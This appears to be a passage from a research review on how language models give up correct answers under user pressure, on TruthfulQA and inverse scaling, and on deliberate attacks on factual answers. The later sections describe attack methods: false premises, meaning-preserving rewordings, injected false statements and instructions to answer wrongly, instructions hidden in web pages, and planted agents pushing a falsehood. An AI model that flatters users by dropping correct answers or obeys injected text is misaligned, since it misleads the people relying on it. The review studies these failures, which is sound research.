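GPT-3.5 had the lowest score at first and the highest at the end. It had the most errors to correct, and because there were only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always made it right. It may have reconsidered well, or it may have tended to answer "flawed" when challenged, which would have raised its score if most of the reasoning was flawed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect correction rate is based on only about ten wrong answers.

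### The early finding that larger models agree more

The first results on size looked like inverse scaling. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that Anthropic's models agreed with users more as they grew, up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Google's PaLM models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. The share of answers that matched the user's view rose by 19.8 percent from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by a further 10.0 percent at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, raised that share by 26.0 percent on the smallest model.

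These questions came from surveys on politics, philosophy and language research, and none had a correct answer. Each prompt described a user who held a particular view. The results therefore show that opinion sycophancy grows with model size, but not whether larger models give up facts more easily. Wei and colleagues also suggest a less worrying explanation, that larger models may just be better at working out which option matches the user's view.

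Their second test, which had correct answers, used 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, every instruction-tuned PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, models of all sizes tended to agree too. The models' size affected how well the researchers could fix this. They trained the models on claims whose truth was unrelated to the user's stated opinion, leaving out any claim a model could not judge on its own. The larger models then rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever opinion the user stated, but the 8-billion-parameter model began agreeing with all of them.

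*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, which challenges a model after it has answered. Across ten models, seven tasks and 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percent on average. The 46 percent includes wrong answers, which every model changed more often than right ones. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones.

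The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was slightly more robust than the 7-billion one, dropping 58.8 percent of its correct answers compared with 65.5 percent. Its accuracy still fell further, by 16.8 points compared with 13.7, partly because it started with more correct answers.

### How firmly a model holds an answer

A model keeps its answer when it prefers that answer by more than the user's message can shift it. De Marez and colleagues measure the preference, which they call the truth margin, as

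S₀ = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer),

where P is the probability the model gives each answer before any pressure. If the user's message reduces this difference by more than S₀, the model flips.

Suppose one model gives Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 10 percent, a log-odds margin of 2.2, and a second gives them 70 and 30 percent, a margin of 0.85. If the user's remark lowers both margins by 1.5, the first model still favors Canberra, now by about 67 to 33 percent, and the second switches to Sydney. The remark influenced both models equally, but judged by flip rate, the first would appear robust and the second sycophantic.

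De Marez and colleagues applied this to 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, using only questions that each model could answer. The models dropped the correct answer 55 percent of the time when told that an expert endorsed a wrong one. When the user said they believed the wrong answer, the models dropped the correct one 17 percent of the time if the user sounded very unsure and 47 percent if the user sounded very sure. Messages that added social context without endorsing an answer, such as the user saying they were a professor, had this effect less than 1 percent of the time.

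Size was the main influence on how vulnerable a model was to its most damaging message, but its effect depended on post-training. Instruction tuning usually made large models more robust but could make small ones less robust. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones had a larger truth margin and were less sensitive to pressure. Among models without instruction tuning, larger ones also had a larger margin but were slightly more sensitive. This resembles Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming result, in which size helped only the models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

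Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, testing 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different stages of training. They found that deferring to a claim in the question begins in pre-training, while giving up an answer in conversation comes mostly from post-training. Every model without post-training already moved further towards a professor's claim than towards an unreliable stranger's. But when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models largely kept their answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held most loosely, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly.

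Post-trained models were also much more likely to follow the user's suggestion when it came after their answer. They followed "I think the answer is X" on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they could answer correctly when it came with the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came afterward. A test that puts the user's view in the question can therefore make models seem much less likely to drop a correct answer than they are in conversation.

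Yao and colleagues also tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, using claims placed in the question. Among models without post-training, larger ones were only slightly better at keeping their answers, and the same claims shifted large and small models by similar amounts. De Marez and colleagues found that size helped, but their smallest models had only 0.3 billion parameters, so much of the benefit may come below 7 billion.

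### Larger models on factual questions

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) uses the largest set of questions, about 42,000 with short, checkable answers. The researchers tested 14 models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. They gave each model every question without a user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways. They calculated a separate rate for each combination of first answer and opinion.

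| First answer | User's opinion | What the rate counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Model becomes wrong | 19.5% |
| Right | Right | Model becomes wrong | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Model becomes right | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Model becomes right | 9.6% |

The 4.5 percent is a useful control because a user who agrees with a correct answer gives the model no reason to change it. This rate therefore reflects instability, or flaws in the automatic marking, more than deference. The 19.5 percent probably includes some of the same noise.

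Larger models abandoned correct answers less often when the user offered a wrong one. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, after which the trend flattened. But when a model's own answer was wrong and the user suggested a different wrong answer, larger models were no better at correcting themselves. When the user supplied the right answer, larger models in most families accepted it more often, though Mistral's were the main exception. Every model was more accurate with a correct opinion in the prompt than with an incorrect one.

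The wording "we think the answer is" had the strongest effect, cutting average accuracy to 28 percent, 29 points below the result without an opinion. Seo and colleagues note that this wording may change the task as well as the pressure, because "we" implies that the model already shares the view. Claims of expertise made little difference, although an expert's endorsement was the most effective message in De Marez and colleagues' test. Seo and colleagues presented every opinion with the question, so their study measures deference to a claim in the prompt rather than whether a model drops an answer it has already given when the user objects.

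Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models in conversation, asking them up to 568 trivia questions and following each answer with four kinds of objection: a plain doubt, an appeal to authority, an expression of distress and an appeal to what other people think. Each kind had five wordings. Before the test, they predicted that objections would do more harm than good at every model size.

| Model | Parameters | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio |
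|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

The ratio falls steadily in both families, but nearly all of the fall comes from the correction rate. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, corrections become more than six times as frequent, while the flip rate, the share of right answers abandoned, falls only from 17.9 to 15.1 percent. Llama's flip rate falls from 34.6 to 31.9 percent after rising in between. Qwen's flip rate does halve from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the largest, so there is some evidence that size helps robustness,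 but much less than the ratio suggests.

The ratio also compares rates rather than numbers of answers. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and changes its answers at the same rates as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. If the user objected to every answer, the model would drop about 121 right answers and correct about 46 wrong ones. The break-even formula from *Room to Reconsider* implies that objections would lower this model's accuracy whenever it started above about 60 percent.

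The correction rates are also less reliable than the flip rates. The researchers kept only questions that a model had passed in a simple text-matching check, and a judge model then graded the first answers again. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 381 questions passed the check and the judge accepted 345 of the answers. That left at most 36 questions for measuring corrections, all of which the two checks had graded differently. In a human review of 200 replies, the judge's most common error was marking a right answer wrong, so some apparent corrections may be cases where the first answer was already right.

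### When a weak model looks robust

The smallest Qwen model dropped fewer correct answers than the next two sizes up. It also gave far fewer correct answers to begin with, so its test may have been easier.

A weak model can also appear to resist pressure because it can't do what the pressure requires. Suppose a user adds a wrong hint to a hard maths problem, and the test counts a failure only when the model gives the hinted answer. A strong model can construct a plausible argument for the hinted answer. A weak one may give a different wrong answer, which the test would count as resisting the hint. If it can't solve the problem without the hint either, it had no correct answer to drop. Small models can look resistant to complicated jailbreaks for the same reason.

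### A direction inside the model

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked inside the models for a sign of giving in. Each layer of a model represents the conversation as a long list of numbers. The researchers took these numbers just before the model's second reply and averaged them separately for flips and holds on the same questions. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a new conversation's position along it gives a score for how likely the model is to flip.

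They measured how well this worked by the chance that a randomly chosen flip would score higher than a randomly chosen hold, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They had set 0.70 in advance as the minimum for a useful direction. No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer reached it. The result was 0.778 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.720 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.710 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

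A direction that predicts flips does not necessarily cause them, so the researchers removed it from the model's activity and repeated the test. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the flip rate fell by about a quarter, from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. In the Llama model, removing the direction had no detectable effect. The researchers did not run this test on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Earlier work on refusals, on which they based the test, found that removing a single direction could eliminate refusal. Giving in to a user seems to depend less on a single direction, though the evidence that the direction plays any causal role comes from one model. The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections, since the flips and holds for each question always came from different kinds of objection.

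### When the wording decides the ranking

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and took the difference as the effect of pressure. Some objections asserted the opposite answer, and others disputed the model's answer without proposing another.

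Ten of the models were ranked on 240 short moral scenarios under two kinds of wording, one in which the user asserted the opposite view and one in which the user mildly disputed the answer. Rankings under the two kinds were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01, though different wordings of the same kind gave similar rankings, with correlations above 0.8. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 points more often when the user asserted the opposite view, but only 4.0 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The smaller model would therefore appear more robust in a study that used only asserted opinions, but less robust in one that used only disputes.

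This result alone shows only that tests of opinion sycophancy are fragile, because moral verdicts are not facts. Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers. Asserted opinions had moved GPT-5 mini the most on the moral scenarios, but its arithmetic answers barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answers almost everywhere, and dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones.

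Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite, because it redid the calculation. It showed numerical working in 15 percent of replies when the user did not object, and in 70 to 91 percent under most of the polite objections. When it showed working, it ended on the correct side at least 84 percent of the time. A model that can check an answer during the conversation may defend it well even if it is just as inclined to please the user.

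Wording can also distort the results of factual tests. SycEval found that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. But at the two mildest levels of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues made both versions name one, the result reversed in three of the five comparisons.

Gullibility and correctability also changed differently when the user's objection named an answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of right answers abandoned rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose from 12.1 to 77.8 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of right answers abandoned stayed at 1 or 2 percent, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose from 13.8 to 42.4 percent. A combined rate of following the user would rise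 for both models, although only the Qwen2.5 model became worse at defending facts.

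## Testing for common misconceptions

A model can get a fact wrong without any pressure from the user. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers they learn from human writing. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest models in the first tests were usually the least truthful, which made TruthfulQA the best-known example of inverse scaling.

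### Choosing and scoring the questions

Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions themselves. They tested each question in a first batch several times on the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used that experience to write another 380 "unfiltered" questions that they expected people and models to get wrong, but did not test these on GPT-3.

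An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is a true answer. Human judges therefore also rated whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94 percent of the questions truthfully, and 87 percent both truthfully and informatively.

### Why better prediction can mean more falsehoods

Some errors should become rarer as models grow. When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812, but the correct product is 152,643. Learning to predict text more accurately should reduce such errors, because most written arithmetic is correct.

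When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, however, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 repeated the superstition that you will have seven years of bad luck. The 6.7-billion-parameter version said that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The 350-million-parameter version answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative.

Suppose 60 percent of the relevant training text repeats the superstition and 40 percent describes broken glass. A model that gives the superstition a probability of 20 percent has an average pre-training penalty of about 1.05, while one that gives it 60 percent has the lowest possible penalty, 0.67. Lin and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next token. In this simplified case, the model with the lower penalty would always predict bad luck, and the other would always describe the glass.

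### The original trend

Lin and colleagues tested four model families: GPT-3, its predecessor GPT-2, the open GPT-Neo/J models, and UnifiedQA, a family trained specifically to answer questions. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each. The last column shows the share of informative answers that were also true.

| Family | Parameters | True | Informative | True, among informative answers |
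|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million, 175 billion | 37.0%, 20.4% | 72.7%, 97.6% | 20%, 19% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million, 6 billion | 43.6%, 26.8% | 54.3%, 90.0% | 19%, 20% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million, 1.5 billion | 35.4%, 29.3% | 68.8%, 89.8% | 18%, 23% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million, 2.8 billion | 58.0%, 54.0% | 49.2%, 64.5% | 16%, 30% |

The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 17 points less truthful than the 125-million-parameter model in the same family. But much of the small models' truthfulness came from answers with almost no information. Among informative answers, the share that was true hardly changed with model size in GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J and rose in the other two families.

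Evasion can't explain the whole trend, because the trend also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the test. This version compared the probabilities a model gave to prepared true and false answers, so the model could not avoid the question. GPT-J was still 12 percent less truthful than the smallest model in its family. However, no model did significantly better than guessing.

### Odd wording and selection

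The questions might have confused larger models for reasons unrelated to misconceptions. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. For example, they changed a question about where fortune cookies originated to ask about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better on these controls in every family. The researchers also paraphrased the original questions, and the larger GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones. Strange syntax was therefore probably not the cause, though some subtler weakness in how models handle meaning could have been.

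A more serious objection is that Lin and colleagues removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right, which would lower its score even if size had no effect. The unfiltered questions provide a partial test. On these, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. On all 817 questions, the score fell between those last two models, from 0.236 to 0.209. Removing questions therefore seems to have caused the final part of GPT-3's decline, but not the earlier part.

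Results from other model families support this. GPT-Neo/J played no role in the filtering, yet its score on the unfiltered questions also fell, from 0.384 to 0.287. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) later tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the multiple-choice versions. Accuracy fell as parameter count and the amount of training text increased, and further training lowered it more in the larger models. But the questions came from people who had studied GPT-3's mistakes, and models trained on similar web text may share those mistakes.

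DeepMind's Gopher models did not show the same decline. *Scaling Language Models*, the 2021 paper that introduced them, reports multiple-choice accuracy of 21.7 percent at 1.4 billion parameters, 23.0 percent at 7.1 billion and 29.5 percent at 280 billion. Guessing would score 22.6 percent. When the models were not shown the choices, as in the original test, accuracy still rose, from 22.5 to 27.3 percent. Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement, because DeepMind had collected the training text about a year before TruthfulQA appeared. Gopher's developers suggest that more representative training text may have helped. The 1.3-point rise between the two smaller models could easily be chance, so most of the evidence for improvement comes from the largest model.

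### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The early TruthfulQA results helped inspire a public contest to find other tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. The organisers also tested submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to guard against tasks that exploited the quirks of one model family.

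McKenzie and colleagues identify four likely causes of inverse scaling. One is unwanted imitation, in which a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at predicting the mistakes in it. They put TruthfulQA in this group, along with one of the contest's winning tasks, which tests a logical inference called modus tollens. For example, if John has a dog whenever he has a pet, and he has no dog, then he has no pet. People often get such inferences wrong, and the larger models did too.

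The trend on many of these tasks did not last. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, accuracy fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. They also cite TruthfulQA as an earlier example of a U-shaped trend.

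On the modus tollens task, PaLM's accuracy was 100 percent at 1 billion parameters, zero at 8 billion, 57.7 percent at 62 billion and 76.0 percent at 540 billion. The correct answer was always "yes", so a model could get a perfect score without understanding the question. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier task that interferes with the intended one, and that large models learn to ignore it. With misconceptions, a medium-sized model might learn the superstition about mirrors, and a larger one might also learn not to repeat it in answer to a factual question. McKenzie and colleagues think this kind of recovery is harder to predict when errors come from imitation than when they come from a simple distraction, because training continues to reward accurate imitation.

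### Instructions and feedback training

Prompting the largest GPT-3 model to avoid common myths made its answers more truthful mainly by making it decline to answer. Lin and colleagues gave it a prompt about a professor who avoids such myths and declines to comment unless completely certain. True answers rose from 20.4 to 58.1 percent, but informative answers fell from 97.6 to 63.3 percent. If the model knew both the superstition and the correct answer, the prompt did little to make it choose the correct one, since answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 percent.

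Post-training had a clearer effect on the trend with size. Anthropic trained a series of models to behave as if they always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Multiple-choice scores for these models rose at the largest sizes, while the same series without this training showed the original decline. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, also improved at its largest sizes.

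OpenAI gave GPT-3 the ability to search the web and trained it with human feedback. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that larger versions of the resulting model gave true and informative answers more often, which was not the case for GPT-3. Since OpenAI added web search and feedback together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Feedback training can also make models less truthful. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 percent across the models and training methods tested. Most of the drop came from training the models on example answers, before they learned from people's preferences.

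Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom created the benchmark, write in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that recent pre-trained models seem to improve with scale, which would reverse the original decline even without post-training. They were unsure whether the reversal also holds when models write their own answers, which is how the 2021 study measured its main result. Chat models score much higher than pre-trained models of similar general capability, which suggests that post-training still helps.

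### Leaked questions and flawed answers

TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so later models may have seen the questions and answers during training. This alone could make scores rise with model size, because larger models memorise more of their training text. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) examined 13 benchmarks and found that in eight of them, more than half the items seemed to overlap with the training text of the first Llama models. Larger Llama models usually gained more from the overlap.

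One way to detect leakage is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, then see whether models do worse on them. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applies this method to only the unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA. Writing new counterparts to the other 437 would require the version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues used for filtering, which is no longer available.

A separate problem is that a model can rule out some multiple-choice answers without knowing anything about the subject. If only one choice can be correct and two mean the same thing, both must be wrong. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could score 79.6 percent without seeing the question, though a working version scored about 67 percent.

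Evans and colleagues responded with a version of the test that offers one true and one false answer to each question. Nearly all models did better on this version than on the original, even though it lacked the extra choices that could have given away the answer. This suggests that models had not relied much on Turner's rules.

The new version has other clues to the right answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25 percent of its true answers open with a negation such as "no", compared with 6 percent of its false ones. True answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. A simple classifier that used six such features, and never saw the questions, was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing the pairs with the strongest clues left 476 of 790 and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2 percent. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the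 same (rank correlation 0.915), so the clues probably inflate scores more than they distort comparisons between models.

The answer key is also open to dispute. An outside checker disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7 of 100 sampled questions, partly because the checker made mistakes. After investigating, Lin and colleagues estimated that informed readers would dispute 2 to 6 percent of their judgements, and they revised 43 questions. Some answers, such as the year of the most recent pandemic, can also go out of date. Small differences between models that score above 90 percent therefore mean little.

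### More recent models

Evans and colleagues judged in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, while the open models they tested had room to improve. There seem to be no comparable results by model size for the frontier models of late 2026. A high score for one of them would be hard to interpret anyway, because developers have had years to train on these questions or similar ones.

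Larger models still do worse on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which small models averaged 66.1 percent and large ones 41.5 percent. These made up 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the problems in each benchmark. They cover mathematics, reading, science and common sense rather than misconceptions specifically. The researchers selected them because larger models did worse on them, so part of the gap comes from the selection, much as it did when TruthfulQA's questions were filtered against GPT-3.

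### Difficult questions are not attacks

Lin and colleagues call their questions adversarial because they chose them to expose a weakness in language models. But every model tested since 2021 has been given the same questions. No one revises a question after reading the model's answer, asks it hundreds of times or argues when the answer is correct. Lin and colleagues warn that a good score is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a long conversation with someone trying to mislead it.

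TruthfulQA also measures clean accuracy, whereas a jailbreak's success rate should include only requests that the model would otherwise refuse. If a model answers 10 percent of TruthfulQA questions falsely and an adaptive attacker overcomes 60 percent of its refusals, the difference doesn't show that the model defends facts better than safety rules.

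## Deliberate attacks on factual answers

An attacker can work as hard to get a false answer from a model as to get a harmful one. Researchers have tried five main approaches, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | A claim placed before the question | The model leaves the claim uncorrected |
| Rewording | The wording of the question, but not its meaning | The answer is false, or the supplied evidence does not support it |
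| Injected text | Text added to someone else's question | The model gets a question wrong that it had answered correctly |
| Argument for a false sum | Text inserted into an arithmetic problem | The model gives a wrong total |
| Group pressure | One or three of the ten agents in a discussion | An honest agent gives the false answer in private |

Success means something different in each row, so we can't compare the rates directly. A false answer can also have different causes. The attack may have fooled the model, which will then repeat the falsehood when asked for its own view. The model may only be accepting a premise that it would reject if asked about it directly. Or it may be following an instruction to say something false while still favouring the true answer.

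### False premises in the question

*Battling Misinformation* (Sakib, Das and Ahmed, 2025) tested eight open models with 3.8 to 16 billion parameters. Each prompt made a false claim, such as that the sun rises in the west, and then asked a related question. The attack succeeded if the model answered without correcting the claim. When the prompt presented the claim as common knowledge, success rates ranged from 4.8 percent for Llama 3.1 to 73.7 percent for Falcon, although the two models are about the same size (8 and 7 billion parameters).

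Introducing the claim with "I think" made the attack less successful on six of the models, but on Phi-3 the success rate rose from 52.6 to 91.9 percent, which moved it from fifth most robust to least robust. Some of the claims were only slightly wrong. For example, none of the eight models objected to the claim that the Sistine Chapel is in Rome, though it is in Vatican City, which Rome surrounds.

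*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders et al., 2026) contains 400 questions of this kind about health, finance and law. A judge model graded each reply on whether a reader would realise that the premise was false. One prompt contained the false claim that the cash-to-revenue ratio is a common measure of solvency, followed by a question about what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. All six models failed on this prompt, but a model can answer the question correctly without using the false claim.

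The researchers also counted the correct facts in longer answers from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It averaged 7.70 correct facts when the question contained a false premise and 7.65 when it did not. Overall, the false premises did little damage to the rest of the answer, though the effect varied from a loss of 0.80 facts in health to a gain of 0.97 in law. In many of the failures, the models may therefore have gone along with a premise. Others may be due to ignorance, since neither study counted only facts that the models had shown they knew.

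### Rewordings that keep the meaning

*The Illusionist's Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make the TruthfulQA questions less readable, less formal and less concrete. GPT-4o also rated how false the replies were, from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 3.89 to 6.09 for a Llama 2 model and from 2.45 to 4.13 for Gemini 2.0. Llama's rating rose by more points, but Gemini's rose by a larger percentage (69 percent compared with 57), so which model looks more robust depends on the measure. When Gemini was given search results, its rating still rose from 2.00 to 3.40.

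This attack did not use the target's replies to improve the wording. Some of the rewritten questions may also have changed in meaning. The rewritten questions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.66, where identical questions score 1 and random ones scored 0.07. *SECA* points out that very similar questions can have different answers, such as finding p when 24 = 2p and when 24 = 3p.

*SECA* therefore uses a second model to check that the two versions imply each other and have the same correct answer. The search then keeps the passing versions that make a chosen wrong answer most likely. The researchers used 347 multiple-choice questions that all their target models could answer. Wordier questions with a more varied vocabulary were more likely to cause errors. The targets included two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, but the researchers mainly compared methods of attack.

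*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applied the idea to models that answer from supplied passages. The attacker could reword the question but not change the passages, and succeeded if the model gave an answer that the passages did not support. Rewording reduced the models' faithfulness to the passages by up to 50 percent, with the largest fall on GPT-5 mini. Some searches pushed the model towards saying it could not answer, so not every success was a false statement.

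### False statements in the context

A browser extension or another program between the user and the model could add text to a question without the user's knowledge. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, simulated this on seven models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly. The models gave wrong answers 55.3 percent of the time when the added text was an instruction to answer wrongly, 42.9 percent when it was a false statement about the subject, and 26.3 percent when it was a statement about something unrelated.

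An unrelated statement gives a model no reason to change its answer, so many of the errors that follow one probably come from distraction or from answers that were already unstable. If the same errors would have occurred with the false statements, the falsehood accounts for only about 17 of the 42.9 percentage points.

Telling a model to answer wrongly was the most effective attack, but a model that obeys may still represent the facts correctly. GPT-4o mini gave wrong answers 85.3 percent of the time when told to, and Fastowski and colleagues suspect that training it to follow instructions made it more vulnerable. They also measured the probability that models assigned to the tokens they generated. On one set of trivia questions, Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo model averaged 90 percent without an attack, 88 percent after a false statement and 70 percent when told to answer wrongly. The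 drop to 70 percent doesn't show that the model still rated the correct answer as more likely to be true, because a question usually has many wrong answers and the probability is spread among them.

A model is sometimes right to accept a supplied statement that contradicts what it learned. For example, if a company gives a model its current staff list, which names a chief executive appointed after the model's training ended, the model should answer from the list. A model that always followed the supplied text would score perfectly on a test like Sharma and colleagues', but would fail almost every time the text was false. A model that always ignored the text would have the opposite results.

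A fair test therefore has to make clear whether the model should treat the text as evidence, and the model needs a good reason to doubt any statement it is supposed to reject. If a document said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the best reply would report the claim and point out the mistake. *Injecting Falsehoods* told its models to answer in one to three words, so they could hardly do this.

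### Arguments for a false sum

In an early study of stronger attacks, *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) tried to make models accept false sums such as 2 + 2 = 5. They had one language model write arguments for a false total, then inserted each argument into the problem to test it. Unlike most adversarial suffixes, these arguments were readable English. They worked on every model tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, although the Claude models were the most resistant. Getting a model to give one particular wrong total was almost as easy as getting it to make any mistake.

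Frontier models could already add single digits, so these failures weren't due to an inability to do the arithmetic. The arguments may not have persuaded the models either. The test prompts contained arguments for 5 and stopped just before the total, so the models may have answered 5 only because it was the likely continuation of the text.

Before adversarial training, a small PaLM 2 model accepted a false equation almost as soon as it appeared in the prompt. Afterwards, the model resisted until the prompt contained thousands of copies. But one of the researchers' hand-written attacks still worked as well as before, and further training made the model much worse at copying text, including true equations.

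Zaremba and colleagues ran a clearer version of this test on OpenAI's o1 models. They told the models to ignore everything in a marked part of the prompt and let the attacker write only there, so any influence on the answer was a failure by the model. Longer reasoning usually pushed the attacks' success rate towards zero. But some attacks also failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because it couldn't do what the attacker wanted, such as multiplying the correct answer by seven. These attacks succeeded more often with slightly more reasoning and less often with much more.

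The same researchers hid instructions in web pages that contained the correct answer to a factual question. In most settings, the models ignored the instructions almost every time if they reasoned enough. Wu and colleagues also found that open models resisted injected instructions better when they reasoned longer, but the models' results on harmful requests stayed about the same.

### Agents that repeat the same falsehood

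Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, one or three of the copies kept arguing for a particular false answer, and the others were not warned. After each round, the researchers privately asked each honest copy for its answer. They tested six models on 143 questions.

Without an attacker, only 0.6 percent of honest agents ended up giving the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8 percent, and three raised it to 60.5 percent. Being in a group with other honest agents offered little protection. A single honest agent paired with one attacker adopted the false answer 45.6 percent of the time. On the same questions, the rate was 39.3 percent for the nine honest agents in a group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

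Honest agents that had switched also seemed to persuade others. With three attackers, an agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9 percent if no other honest agent had switched and 66 percent if at least five had. But part of this increase may come from the questions, because the agents were copies of one model, and if one was unsure of a fact, the others probably were too.

#### Private answers and public statements

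The attackers changed what the honest agents answered in private more than what they said to the group. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6 percent of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. Those that still gave the true answer in private publicly endorsed the false one in 2.3 percent of their turns, but they rejected it only 61.9 percent of the time.

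A private answer might only report what the group had said, so Huang and colleagues then asked the agents for their own views. The agents repeated 86.4 percent of their false answers. The share giving the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent before the discussions began, so by this test the attackers had fooled most of the agents. The effect may last only as long as the conversation, because the discussion did not change the models' parameters.

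#### Knowledge and robustness

Models with the same accuracy before the discussion could differ greatly in how often they abandoned correct answers under pressure. On one set of 40 questions, Tencent's Hy3 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS each answered 85 percent correctly before the discussion. Under pressure from three attackers, Hy3 switched to the false answer on 25 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, while GPT-OSS switched on 80 percent.

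A short test would also have been misleading. Across all the questions, GPT-OSS was the least affected of the six models after one round, with 23 percent of its honest agents giving the false answer. Its rate then rose and levelled off at about 76 percent, the highest of any model, while Hy3's levelled off at 31 percent. Rankings in jailbreak tests can also change with the number of attempts.

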